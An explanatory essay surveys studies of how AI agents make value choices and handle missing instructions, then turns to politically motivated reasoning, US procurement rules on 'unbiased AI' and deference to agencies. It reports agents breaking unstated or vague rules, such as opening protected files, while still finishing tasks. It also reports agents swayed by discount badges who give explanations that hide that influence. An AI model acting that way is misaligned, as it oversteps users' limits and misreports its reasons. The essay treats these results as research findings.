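*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of six language models with those of 100 Americans on 30 tasks, such as choosing a flight, working out a tip and editing an email. Each model did every task 100 times. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 tasks, and at least some of the models differed significantly from one another on 27.

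One task was to divide ten students into two study groups, given their midterm scores. People generally spread the strong students across both groups, so the groups' average scores differed by 6.2 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o did much the same, with a gap of 4.6 points. The other five models usually put the high scorers in one group and the low scorers in the other, which produced average gaps of 17.2 to 28.0 points.

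A teacher can reasonably divide a class into mixed-ability groups or group students by ability. In mixed groups the stronger students can help the weaker ones, while separate groups let everyone work at their own pace. How much students learn under each arrangement is a factual question, but whether to favour the strongest students or the weakest is a value question. A teacher who used the first grouping a model suggested would be making that value choice without knowing it.

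Two of the tasks resemble parts of the conference trip. In one, participants chose among four flights, and the one with the lowest emissions cost more. Of the people, 28 percent chose it. Two models chose it about half the time, and the other four chose it between 0 and 17 percent of the time. In the other task, participants could buy a battery for $12.50 from a shop that sells its customers' data or for $15 from one that doesn't. All six models paid the extra $2.50 every time, but only 70 percent of the people did.

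The researchers collected most of the data in August and September 2024, when GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were already dated. All the models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The human participants were also spending imaginary money, which may have made them more generous. When the researchers changed the order of the options, the models often chose differently, so some apparent preferences may be a habit of picking from a certain place in a list. But no order they tried made the models match the human participants.

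Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant should buy what its own user would buy. If 60 percent of people would choose the greener product, the assistant should find out whether its user is one of them, rather than buy it 60 percent of the time for everybody. A model that differs from the average person therefore isn't necessarily doing badly. By this standard, the battery result is one of the clearest failures, because the 30 percent of people who preferred to save $2.50 would never have got what they wanted from any of the six models.

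### Defaults and discount badges

In a newer experiment, *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four web-browsing agents 14 tasks, such as booking a flight or renting a car, on copies of popular shopping and booking sites. The instructions sometimes described a user with a general value, such as frugality, or a specific preference, such as vegan food, and sometimes gave no such guidance.

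The agents generally followed guidance when they had it, for example by using filters that matched the user's preferences. Without it, they took the shortest route through the site and leaned towards frugality and conformity. An agent with these leanings would probably book the £320 flight to Amsterdam. That might suit a student paying for her own ticket, but not someone giving the opening talk at her employer's expense.

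Some of the copied sites displayed discount labels and best-seller badges, as real ones do, and these often overrode the values in the agents' instructions. The agents gave reasons that made the choice sound consistent with those values, so a user who read the explanation might not notice the badge's influence. Discount labels influence people too, and a frugal user may have good reason to want the discounted item. But when a badge outweighs what the user asked for, the page's designer has more say over the purchase than the user does.

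### Rules that nobody mentioned

The study-group and flight tasks have no correct answer. Other researchers start with a task that has one and remove part of the instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing a recording and setting the permissions on a folder. Each task had one complete version and six that left the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or unstated. The constraints were rules about what the agent could do, such as which files it could open. The researchers tested five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

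| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints unstated | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the vague and unstated versions, finishing rates fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance fell by 73 points. Someone who checked only whether the job was done would barely notice a problem.

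The 4.7 percent figure is less alarming than it looks because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of rules, including those they had withheld, and nobody can reliably follow a rule they have never seen. They also supplied tools that could open protected files, which gave the agents many chances to break the rules. The agents complied almost perfectly when given complete instructions, which suggests that they weren't ignoring rules they knew about. The result for vague constraints is more troubling because those agents had some sign of a restriction and still broke the rules in more than half of the runs.

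The agents seldom asked questions. Across the six incomplete versions, agents on three of the harnesses asked the user a question in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs, and agents on the fourth did so in 26.6 percent. The researchers didn't answer these questions, but they estimated the results if every question had been answered with the complete instructions. Where the constraints were vague or unstated, compliance would have risen by only 4.5 points, to about 30 percent. Where the goal was unstated, the share of runs that did everything right would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. An agent that doesn't know what to produce soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can keep working without knowing a rule.

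Agents can sometimes work out an unstated rule for themselves. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether they do in 205 scenarios set in a simulated iPhone. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files with no backup. The agents couldn't ask questions, but they could investigate before acting, for instance by checking whether a backup existed. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. When agents failed, it was often because they hadn't investigated before acting.

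That pass rate depends partly on how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, which removed the easy ones. They also decided what users expect. Two experts checked each scenario, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that these expectations may not hold across cultures and age groups. In one of their examples, an agent that turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment should perhaps let emergency contacts through, but some patients would want no calls at all.

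### Missed instructions and value choices

In most of the failures in these benchmarks, someone had already settled the matter and the agent didn't find out. For example, if the researcher's employer requires staff to book through a particular travel agency and the agent books elsewhere, anyone with a copy of the travel policy can show that it made a mistake. Choosing the plane over the train is different, because the researcher may never have thought about how much she would pay to emit less, so there may be no answer for the agent to find.

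Benchmarks concentrate on missed instructions because a test needs a correct answer to score against. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) exclude requests that have several valid readings and study only those where the agent lacks information it needs. An agent could therefore score well on such tests and still choose badly between price and emissions. The experiments on everyday tasks and web shopping measure value choices.

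The two problems also need different remedies. An employer can deal with most missed instructions by giving every agent its travel policy once, and the agents in AM-Bench obeyed almost every rule they could see. The employer can also settle some value choices in the policy, for instance by requiring the train for short journeys, but an agent can't look up a choice that nobody has made.

The distinction isn't always sharp. Pu and colleagues give "Book a reasonable flight" as an example of an instruction with a missing constraint. The user might have a £400 budget they forgot to mention, or they might want someone else to decide what is reasonable.

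### Act, ask or propose a change

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule for when an agent should ask about a user's preferences. If an action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, the agent should take it. If each of those preferences can be satisfied, but no single action satisfies them all, the agent should ask. If no action meets the user's requirements, asking about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose relaxing a requirement.

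For the conference trip, suppose the agent thinks the researcher cares most about price, sleep or emissions but doesn't know which. It works out what she would accept in each case.

| If she cares most about | She would accept |
|---|---|
| Price | Either flight |
| Sleep | The Monday flight or the train |
| Emissions | The train |

No option appears in all three rows, so the agent should ask. One well-chosen question is enough, such as whether taking the train is worth an extra £30 and an hour each way. If she says yes, the agent books the train. If she says no, only price and sleep remain, and the Monday flight is acceptable on both, so the agent can book it without finding out which matters more to her. A question about sleep could be less useful, because if she said she didn't mind an early start, price and emissions would remain, and they have no option in common.

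Now suppose the agent can see that she has never shown any interest in emissions. The bottom row no longer applies, and the agent can book the Monday flight without asking her anything. But if her employer will pay no more than £300, none of the options is possible, whatever she prefers. The agent should then propose the least costly change it is allowed to suggest, such as asking the employer for another £20 to cover the early flight.

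Even this proposal can involve a value question. She might prefer to stay in a cheaper hotel far from the venue rather than ask her manager for money. Li and colleagues can identify the change with the lowest penalty because their puzzles assign a penalty to each one, but a real agent would have to guess how much she minds each change.

One study tested models on 4,320 puzzles about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and pairing people. The puzzles came in nearly identical pairs, and only one puzzle in each pair called for asking a question or proposing a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 percent of the puzzles. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in puzzles where it could have acted without asking or proposing a change. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in puzzles of that kind.

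This looks like the opposite of the AM-Bench result, where agents rarely asked. The difference is probably because Li and colleagues' puzzles make the missing information visible and list asking among the possible answers, while the agents in AM-Bench had to notice the gap themselves. Models may ask too much when somebody points out an uncertainty and too little when nobody does.

On 2,160 of the puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 made the right decision 85.7 percent of the time with the original instructions. That rose to 94.2 percent when the instructions specified what an answer must contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

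The puzzles are simpler than real errands because each has only one kind of unknown, and the rule doesn't cover several at once. If the agent knows neither the researcher's priorities nor whether her budget is firm, it would be sensible to check the budget first, since her priorities don't matter if she can't afford any of the options.

The puzzles also specify which preferences the user might have. For the trip, the agent has to list them itself, and that list largely determines the outcome. If the agent doesn't consider that she might care about emissions, it will book the Monday flight without asking her. If it allows for every preference a traveller could have, including a fear of flying and a dislike of trains, no option will suit them all and it will always ask. The rule therefore depends on an earlier judgement about which preferences are likely enough to count. That judgement would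 be even harder in public policy, where the preferences belong to different people.

### What a question costs

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of an agent asking the user questions: it interrupts the user, holds up the work until the answer arrives and, if it happens too often, makes the user trust the agent less. They say an ideal agent would ask only when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks.

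Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the researcher would mind flying, and that a wrong booking would be as bad for her as losing £60. Booking the Monday flight without asking then has an expected loss of £12 (0.2 × £60). If answering a question takes about £2 worth of her attention, the agent should ask. If the chance were only 2 percent, the expected loss would be £1.20 and the agent should book without asking.

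The £60 is awkward because the agent has put a price on her feelings about flying in order to decide whether to ask about them. But it doesn't need an exact figure. With a 20 percent chance of being wrong and a £2 cost of asking, the switching value is £10, so the agent only has to judge whether the wrong booking would be worse for her than losing £10. The loss is also smaller if she can undo the decision. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, the agent can book the flight and then tell her there was a train.

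To see how an agent's questions depend on how disruptive they are, Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its user. In one version, the user was in a live session, waiting to answer. The model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and completed 25.6 percentage points more of the work than it did with nobody to ask. In another, the user was a busy executive whom the model should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It then asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The model kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, which suggests that it could tell to some extent which ones mattered.

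Models also differ widely in how often they ask. In tasks that called for outside software tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 percent. In programming tasks, the figures were 81 percent and zero. Developers have released newer models since, but someone who switches assistants may still be asked to make different choices.

The timing of an agent's questions may matter as much as their number. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model labelled the posts, which date from the end of January to late April 2026. Users were generally content to set limits before the agent started or to review its work at the end. One user had a single standing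 rule for outbound work, "nothing sends without a human".

Users objected to questions in the middle of a job, especially about something they had already approved. One complained that a Mac Mini kept asking permission to do what the user had just requested. Another had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step because the approval messages never appeared where the agent was running. Only 29 percent of posts mainly about the effort of supervising the agent described the user as getting what they valued, compared with 68 percent of posts about how well it did its tasks.

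Reddit users who install an experimental agent aren't typical, and the finding about the timing of questions comes from one researcher's close reading of about 40 excerpts. But the finding fits the conference trip. Before the agent starts, it could ask its one question about the train and get a spending limit. Afterwards it could send her a short list of what it decided, including that it turned down a £15 discount to keep her details private.

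If it asked for approval at each step instead, she would probably start to approve the requests without reading them. None of these studies measured how often people do this, though people commonly accept terms and conditions the same way. Approval without reading is in one respect worse than not being asked, because the agent still makes the value choice but the record shows that she made it, and she may get the blame if her employer objects.

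The wording of the question also matters. "Approve booking for Monday, 18.40?" encourages her to say yes. "The train costs £30 more and takes an hour longer each way, but emits 105 kg less carbon dioxide. Would you prefer it?" lets her weigh the extra money and time against the lower emissions.

An agent can also remember her answer, as Arunasalam and colleagues suggest, so that it doesn't have to ask before every trip. But what she prefers when her employer is paying may not apply to a family holiday. The agent would also be building up a record of her habits, which she may not want.

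## Political facts that are heard as taking sides

The traveller to Amsterdam would probably believe her booking agent if it told her that the train emits less carbon dioxide than the plane. If she asked whether such emissions are warming the planet, the answer would be just as factual, but in the United States it might also sound like a political opinion. People split over some well-supported answers along the same lines as they split over values.

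*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) attributes political disagreement over facts to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to judge evidence partly by how accepting it would affect one's standing in one's own group. Being wrong about climate change does an individual voter no harm, because one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate or on policy. But a voter who disagrees with friends and colleagues about something they care about may lose their trust, or even work. Each person therefore has a reason to believe what their group believes, but a country where everyone does this may never agree on the dangers it faces.

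Kahan and colleagues think very few facts are heard as taking sides. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. They divide when a position on something like climate change, nuclear waste or gun control becomes a sign of loyalty to one side.

### A skin cream and a gun ban

A common explanation for these disputes is that people don't understand the science. If so, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. In 2013 Kahan and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults, who first took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. Each person then read about an invented study. For some it was a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

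| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts and had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse. A higher percentage of patients got better without the cream, but it seems to work because the 223 stands out and the two groups differ in size.

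Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns counted the cities where crime had risen and those where it had fallen. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the same numbers showed that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, numerate people did much better than others, and politics made no difference. When it was about a gun ban, people did better if the right answer suited their side. The gap between those whom the right answer suited and those whom it didn't was about 25 percentage points among people who had scored three on the numeracy test, and 45 points among people who had scored seven.

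Kahan and colleagues think the numerate participants used their ability selectively. They accepted the wrong answer that a quick look at the table suggested if they liked it, but if they disliked it they worked out the percentages, a calculation less numerate people often couldn't do. One of the AI agents in the immigration study similarly looked for a flaw in a result that went against its assigned opinion.

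The central finding was fairly uncertain. The extra division among numerate people was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been as small as 4. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to get the answer right when the table showed that the ban had increased crime. The researchers hadn't predicted this. They suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail, so beliefs about guns may matter as well as party loyalty.

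### Larger samples and other topics

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists only one independent team that reproduced the result, in Australia. It also lists six papers that failed to reproduce it and three with mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the American population. One of the original researchers agreed that the panel met this objection. The new study used the same numbers for five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

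People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their side, so politics still affected their reasoning. But numeracy helped people equally whether or not they liked the result. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. This was the reverse of the original pattern, although the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

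Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found even less partisan difference. Their 1,114 participants read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans interpreted them about equally well.

Together these results make it doubtful that skill with numbers deepens political division, though most of the evidence still shows a modest effect of politics. In all the experiments, people were asked only what a table showed, and someone can read a table about masks correctly and still think the study is wrong.

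### Starting from different beliefs

Partisans differ in their existing beliefs as well as their loyalties. A Democrat who has read that gun bans reduce crime has reason to double-check a table that shows the opposite, just as someone whose bathroom scale shows a gain of 20 kilograms overnight has reason to check the scale.

In three studies, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020, *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*) tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs by measuring those beliefs and adjusting for them. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but no more among analytical people than among others. The effect of prior beliefs was fairly consistently stronger among analytical people.

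Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found something similar when they repeated the gun and skin-cream problems with 1,000 Americans. The original effect appeared when they sorted people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they sorted them by politics. Their volunteers weren't representative, since 53 percent were Democrats and 21 percent were Republicans. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs and found that numeracy strengthened neither their influence nor that of politics, so prior beliefs may not explain the effect either.

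If prior beliefs matter a lot, people can reason perfectly well and still disagree. *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same three researchers as the 2020 paper above, compares people with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should change a belief. Participants rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each one they saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew would be correct two times out of three, and later they rated the statements again. The more analytical participants came closer to the ideal and showed little sign of being more politically biased.

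If a signal that is right two times out of three indicates that a statement is true, Bayes' rule doubles the odds that it is. Someone who starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Someone who starts at 80 percent should move to 89 percent. After both have updated correctly, they are still 56 points apart.

### Trust in the AI system

The same calculation applies to an answer from an AI system, except that people have to judge for themselves how reliable it is. If someone thinks the system is right about a subject with probability a, its "yes" should multiply their odds by

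a / (1 − a).

The table gives the result for a person who starts out 20 percent sure that a claim is true and hears from the system that it is.

| How often the person thinks the system is right on this subject | The person's belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69% |
| 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 14% |

The formula doesn't include the system's actual accuracy. A person who thinks the system does no better than a coin toss on politics learns nothing from a correct answer, and one who thinks its developers have slanted it becomes less likely to believe the truth. Better accuracy would help only if people could see it. They can check a weather forecast the next day, but few can check an answer about the causes of climate change, so their trust may depend on what their friends think of the company that built the system.

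People can also trust a system too much. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn that people who treat an AI's answers as neutral information may absorb the values in them without noticing. They cite experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, and others in which people rejected a system after seeing it make mistakes. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and they accept that nobody knows how often people let AI take over their judgement. A single answer could lead to both too much trust and too little, if readers who share its political tone accept the recommendation along with the facts and readers who dislike the tone reject the facts along with the recommendation.

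### Are people warming the planet?

If someone asks an AI system whether humans are warming the planet, the answer is yes. The world warmed by about 1.1°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, and human activity caused practically all of it. The system could stop there, but most replies would contain more, and a wary reader may conclude from the rest that it is taking sides.

| Part of the reply | Example | What a wary reader may infer |
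|---|---|---|
| Measure | "About 1.1°C" | The system is playing the problem down |
| Measure | "Faster than at any time in at least 2,000 years" | The system is trying to alarm people |
| Caveat | "The climate has also changed naturally in the past" | Scientists aren't sure, or the system is humouring sceptics |
| Wording | "The climate crisis" | The system favours urgent action |
| Addition | "Governments should therefore cut emissions" | The facts were a way to reach a policy |

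The last two entries go beyond the question. "Crisis" both describes and evaluates, as "hateful" does, and whether governments should cut emissions depends on what else they could do with the money. The measures and the caveat are harder. All three are accurate, and a reply that leaves out natural change may look evasive to a sceptic. The best a system can do is include the caveat and explain that natural causes contributed almost nothing to the recent warming.

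An answer can also be slanted when every sentence in it is true. The true statements in *Bayesian or biased?* include one that the average American worker's wages rose during Barack Obama's last four years in office and another that unemployment fell to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. Unemployment had been falling for years before Trump took office, but his supporters might take any mention of this as an attempt to deny him credit. A system that supplied such context only for one party's successes would be biased.

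A developer could look for this by adapting the skin-cream experiment, keeping the evidence the same and changing the subject. For example, the developer could show a model the same table twice, labeled first as a skin-cream trial and then as a study of a gun ban. If the model answers plainly about the cream and hedges about the ban, the politics of the subject has changed the answer. The developer could also swap the parties' names in questions about the economy. These tests would show whether the model applies one standard, but not whether readers will trust it.

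Clearer presentation helps people on both sides. Yu and Opfer drew each row of the table as a bar of the same length, shaded to show how many cities or patients fell into each column. People were 75 percent more likely to answer correctly with the bars than with the table, whether the data supported or contradicted their politics. An AI system could easily draw such bars when someone asks about rates.

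### The American rules on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget followed with a memo in December. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) quotes the memo's two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Under the memo, agencies should also write contracts that they can end if a supplier refuses to correct a breach.

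The Defense Department issued its own guidance in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the guidance applies both principles and treats acknowledging uncertainty as part of "truth-seeking." If the department notifies a supplier in writing that an output seems to break the rules, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. Officials may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

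The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has taken a milder approach. Earlier drafts of its rule included the "unbiased AI principles". The final version, in force since 19 October 2026, requires only reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that one scholar of government purchasing called the neutrality requirement unworkable, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what "ideological content" means.

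The word "unsolicited" is the most useful part of these rules. Someone who asks what is warming the planet hasn't asked what governments should do about it, and an official can check fairly easily whether a reply recommends a policy nobody asked about. The word doesn't help with deciding which measure to use or which caveats to include, because every reply has to make those choices.

"Dogma" is much less useful, since people rarely use the word for their own beliefs. A government official decides whether to send the notice, and officials have political loyalties too. If Kahan and colleagues are right, a true answer that makes the official's side look bad will seem more ideological than one that makes it look good. A supplier could defend a disputed answer by citing the evidence, because the rules also require truthful answers. But a defence takes time and puts a contract at risk, while a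 vague reply gives people little to complain about. Suppliers therefore have some reason to train models to hedge on established facts that the government of the day dislikes. The defence guidance is too new to show whether they will.

The rules are also unlikely to persuade progressives. Conservatives use "woke" for progressive views they reject, so progressives may see a model that passes a test under this order as conservative.

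### When a true answer doesn't end the argument

The proposal to leave value questions to people assumes that once an AI answers a technical question, everyone can move on to the value question. A patient who learns which antibiotic will treat an infection can move on, but a city council debating a handgun ban may be unable to, because half its members may reject the AI's summary of the evidence and vote on their own version of the facts. Even if the AI's answer is right, a collective decision also needs people to accept it.

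Kahan and colleagues accept that values would still divide citizens who agreed on the facts, but they argue that citizens can't pursue any aim effectively if they are wrong about what a policy does. They oppose handing questions about policy effects to experts insulated from politics, because they think ordinary people reason well enough when a fact hasn't become a sign of loyalty. An AI system that ruled on disputed facts would be such an expert.

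People usually decide which experts to believe by consulting others who share their outlook, so each side of the council could name a statistician to check the AI's work. Members from both sides could also agree on which cities and years to compare. Both steps would happen before anyone sees a result. If both statisticians accept the analysis, members have a reason to trust it whatever they think of the company that built the system. This takes weeks and money, so it makes sense only for the few questions that have become political symbols.

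If AI systems avoided politically contested factual questions altogether, they would fail people who need the answers, such as a farmer who has to know whether warming will continue before planting an orchard that will stand for 40 years. Refusing would also mislead people, because a system that answers questions about antibiotics but declines to explain climate change implies that the evidence on climate is weak. And if developers withdrew every answer that made people angry, any group could get a fact removed by being angry enough.

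Unwelcome answers can also persuade people more than their reactions suggest. *Bayesian or biased?* describes a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which women read research that linked heavy coffee drinking to a disease. The heavy coffee drinkers criticised the research more than other readers did, but they also raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Some people who call an AI's answer biased may likewise believe more of it than they admit. If a developer or government agency withdrew answers because of complaints, it could remove some that were changing people's minds.

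## What courts leave to expert agencies in the United States

A judge, unlike a city council, can't put off a decision because the facts are in dispute. When a company or campaign group sues over a federal regulation, the court must work out which parts of the decision belong to judges, which to the agency that wrote the rule and which to Congress. American judges do this by sorting the issues into law, fact and policy. What a statute means is a question of law, how many workers a chemical will kill is a question of fact, and what to do where the statute leaves a choice is a question of policy. The agency acts on Congress's behalf, so the arrangement resembles the proposal for AI, with human specialists in place of the AI system.

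### Leaving more to the experts

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could manage. In Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court threw out the new limit. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers at "significant risk", because the law promised safe workplaces, and a safe workplace can still carry some risk.

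Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, treated whether the law required a significant risk as a legal question and the size of the risk as a factual one. He left OSHA to decide how large a risk is significant, and accepted that this was largely a policy choice. He gave only rough guidance, in two examples whose risks differed by a factor of a million. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wasn't significant, he wrote, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. Justice William Rehnquist voted for the same outcome because he thought Congress had unlawfully left the hardest choice, between workers' lives and industry's money, to an agency.

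In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a prediction that nobody could test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although no permanent storage site existed. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the assumption. The Court reasoned that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

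Judges are badly placed to second-guess such predictions, but the argument from inductive risk suggests a problem with the rule. The less certain a prediction is, the more the choice of assumption depends on which mistake we would rather make. The Court was therefore most deferential where values were likely to matter most.

The next year, the Supreme Court considered the meaning of "stationary source" in Chevron v. NRDC. Companies in areas with dirty air needed a permit before they built a major new source of pollution, and the EPA had decided that a whole factory could count as one source. A company could then add a boiler that emitted 50 tonnes a year without this permit if it cut 50 tonnes elsewhere on the site. The statute was unclear about whether this was allowed. Stevens, writing for the Court, held that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

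Justice Stevens argued that agencies know their field better than judges do. He also argued that agencies should make the policy choices Congress left open, because they answer to an elected president and judges don't. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a report that he privately told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The expertise argument might one day apply to an AI system, but the accountability argument doesn't, since voters can't remove a model.

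In Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001), the Supreme Court took a value question away from the EPA. Industry groups wanted the agency to weigh the cost of compliance when it set national limits for air pollution. The Court held that it may not, because the Clean Air Act tells the EPA to protect public health and this part of the Act doesn't mention cost. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that Congress would not have put such an important instruction in vague words. States can still consider cost when they decide how to meet a limit.

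Congress itself had therefore decided how to weigh health against money, as the proposal for AI would have a principal do. But its decision is hard to follow literally. If a pollutant has no known harmless level, only a limit of zero protects everyone, and the EPA can't ban all driving and cooking. The Administrator, who heads the EPA, has to set a limit above zero without giving cost as the reason.

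### Taking questions back

In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court returned a policy question to Congress. The EPA's Clean Power Plan would have cut emissions partly by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of such economic and political significance, and the Court held that the Clean Air Act didn't give it. The doctrine is like a rule that an AI agent must check with its user before any big purchase, without a definition of "big." Judges decide case by case which questions are major, and their decisions can be controversial.

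Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) arose after the government made herring boat owners pay for observers on board, under a statute that didn't specify whether it could. The Supreme Court used the case to overrule Chevron. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's experience. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the general rules for federal agencies and requires judges to decide questions of law. The ruling left in place the act's much more lenient review of agencies' findings of fact and policy choices.

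The new division between courts and agencies works well only if judges can tell law from fact. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, gave the example of a statute that has the Food and Drug Administration regulate any "protein" as a biological product. Whether a particular chain of amino acids is long or complex enough to be a protein is a question about the meaning of a legal term, but most people would ask a scientist to answer it.

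A year later, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), the Court deferred again. A federal board had approved a railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah, and a lower court faulted it for not studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining closely enough. The Supreme Court held that the law on environmental reports governs what an agency must study, not what it must decide, and that judges should give agencies "substantial" deference on how far to trace a project's effects. A report that stops at the end of the track leaves out most of the railway's effect on the climate, so the choice of where to stop is not just a detail of method.

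Trump v. Slaughter, decided on 29 June 2026, was about the president's control over expert agencies. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The law let a president remove commissioners only for certain reasons, and he didn't claim any of them applied (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Supreme Court had allowed Congress to protect commissioners in this way in Humphrey's Executor (1935), but it overruled that decision by 6 votes to 3, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The reasoning also threatens the independence of agencies that deal with job discrimination and dangerous products, though not of the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

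Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials whom a president can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", in a passage that Texas Standard quotes. This is a good argument about value questions, such as how hard to pursue large companies. It is weaker about questions of fact, because a president who can fire a commissioner for having the wrong priorities can also fire one for finding that a friend's merger would raise prices.

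Caputo reads the recent rulings as an attempt to give decisions to people whom the public can identify and judges can follow. He thinks this also explains why the Court deferred to the agency in Seven County, where deference made the process simpler. His explanation fits the cases, but others might too, and he allows that partisanship may have played a part.

### Nine micrograms

The EPA's limit on fine particles shows how law, fact and policy combine in one number. These particles come from engines, fires and power stations, and are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. In 2024 the EPA cut the limit on their average annual concentration from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air rules, ruled on the change in June 2026. The history below comes mostly from its opinion, *Commonwealth of Kentucky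 v. EPA* (2026).

| Question | Who answered it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do fine particles harm people at levels the old limit allowed? | Scientists | Probably, with more doubt at lower levels |
| How much protection should people have? | Congress | Enough to protect public health, with "an adequate margin of safety" |
| Does the cost of compliance count? | Congress, as the Supreme Court read the law in 2001 | No |
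| Which number gives that protection? | The Administrator | 12 in 2020, 9 in 2024 |

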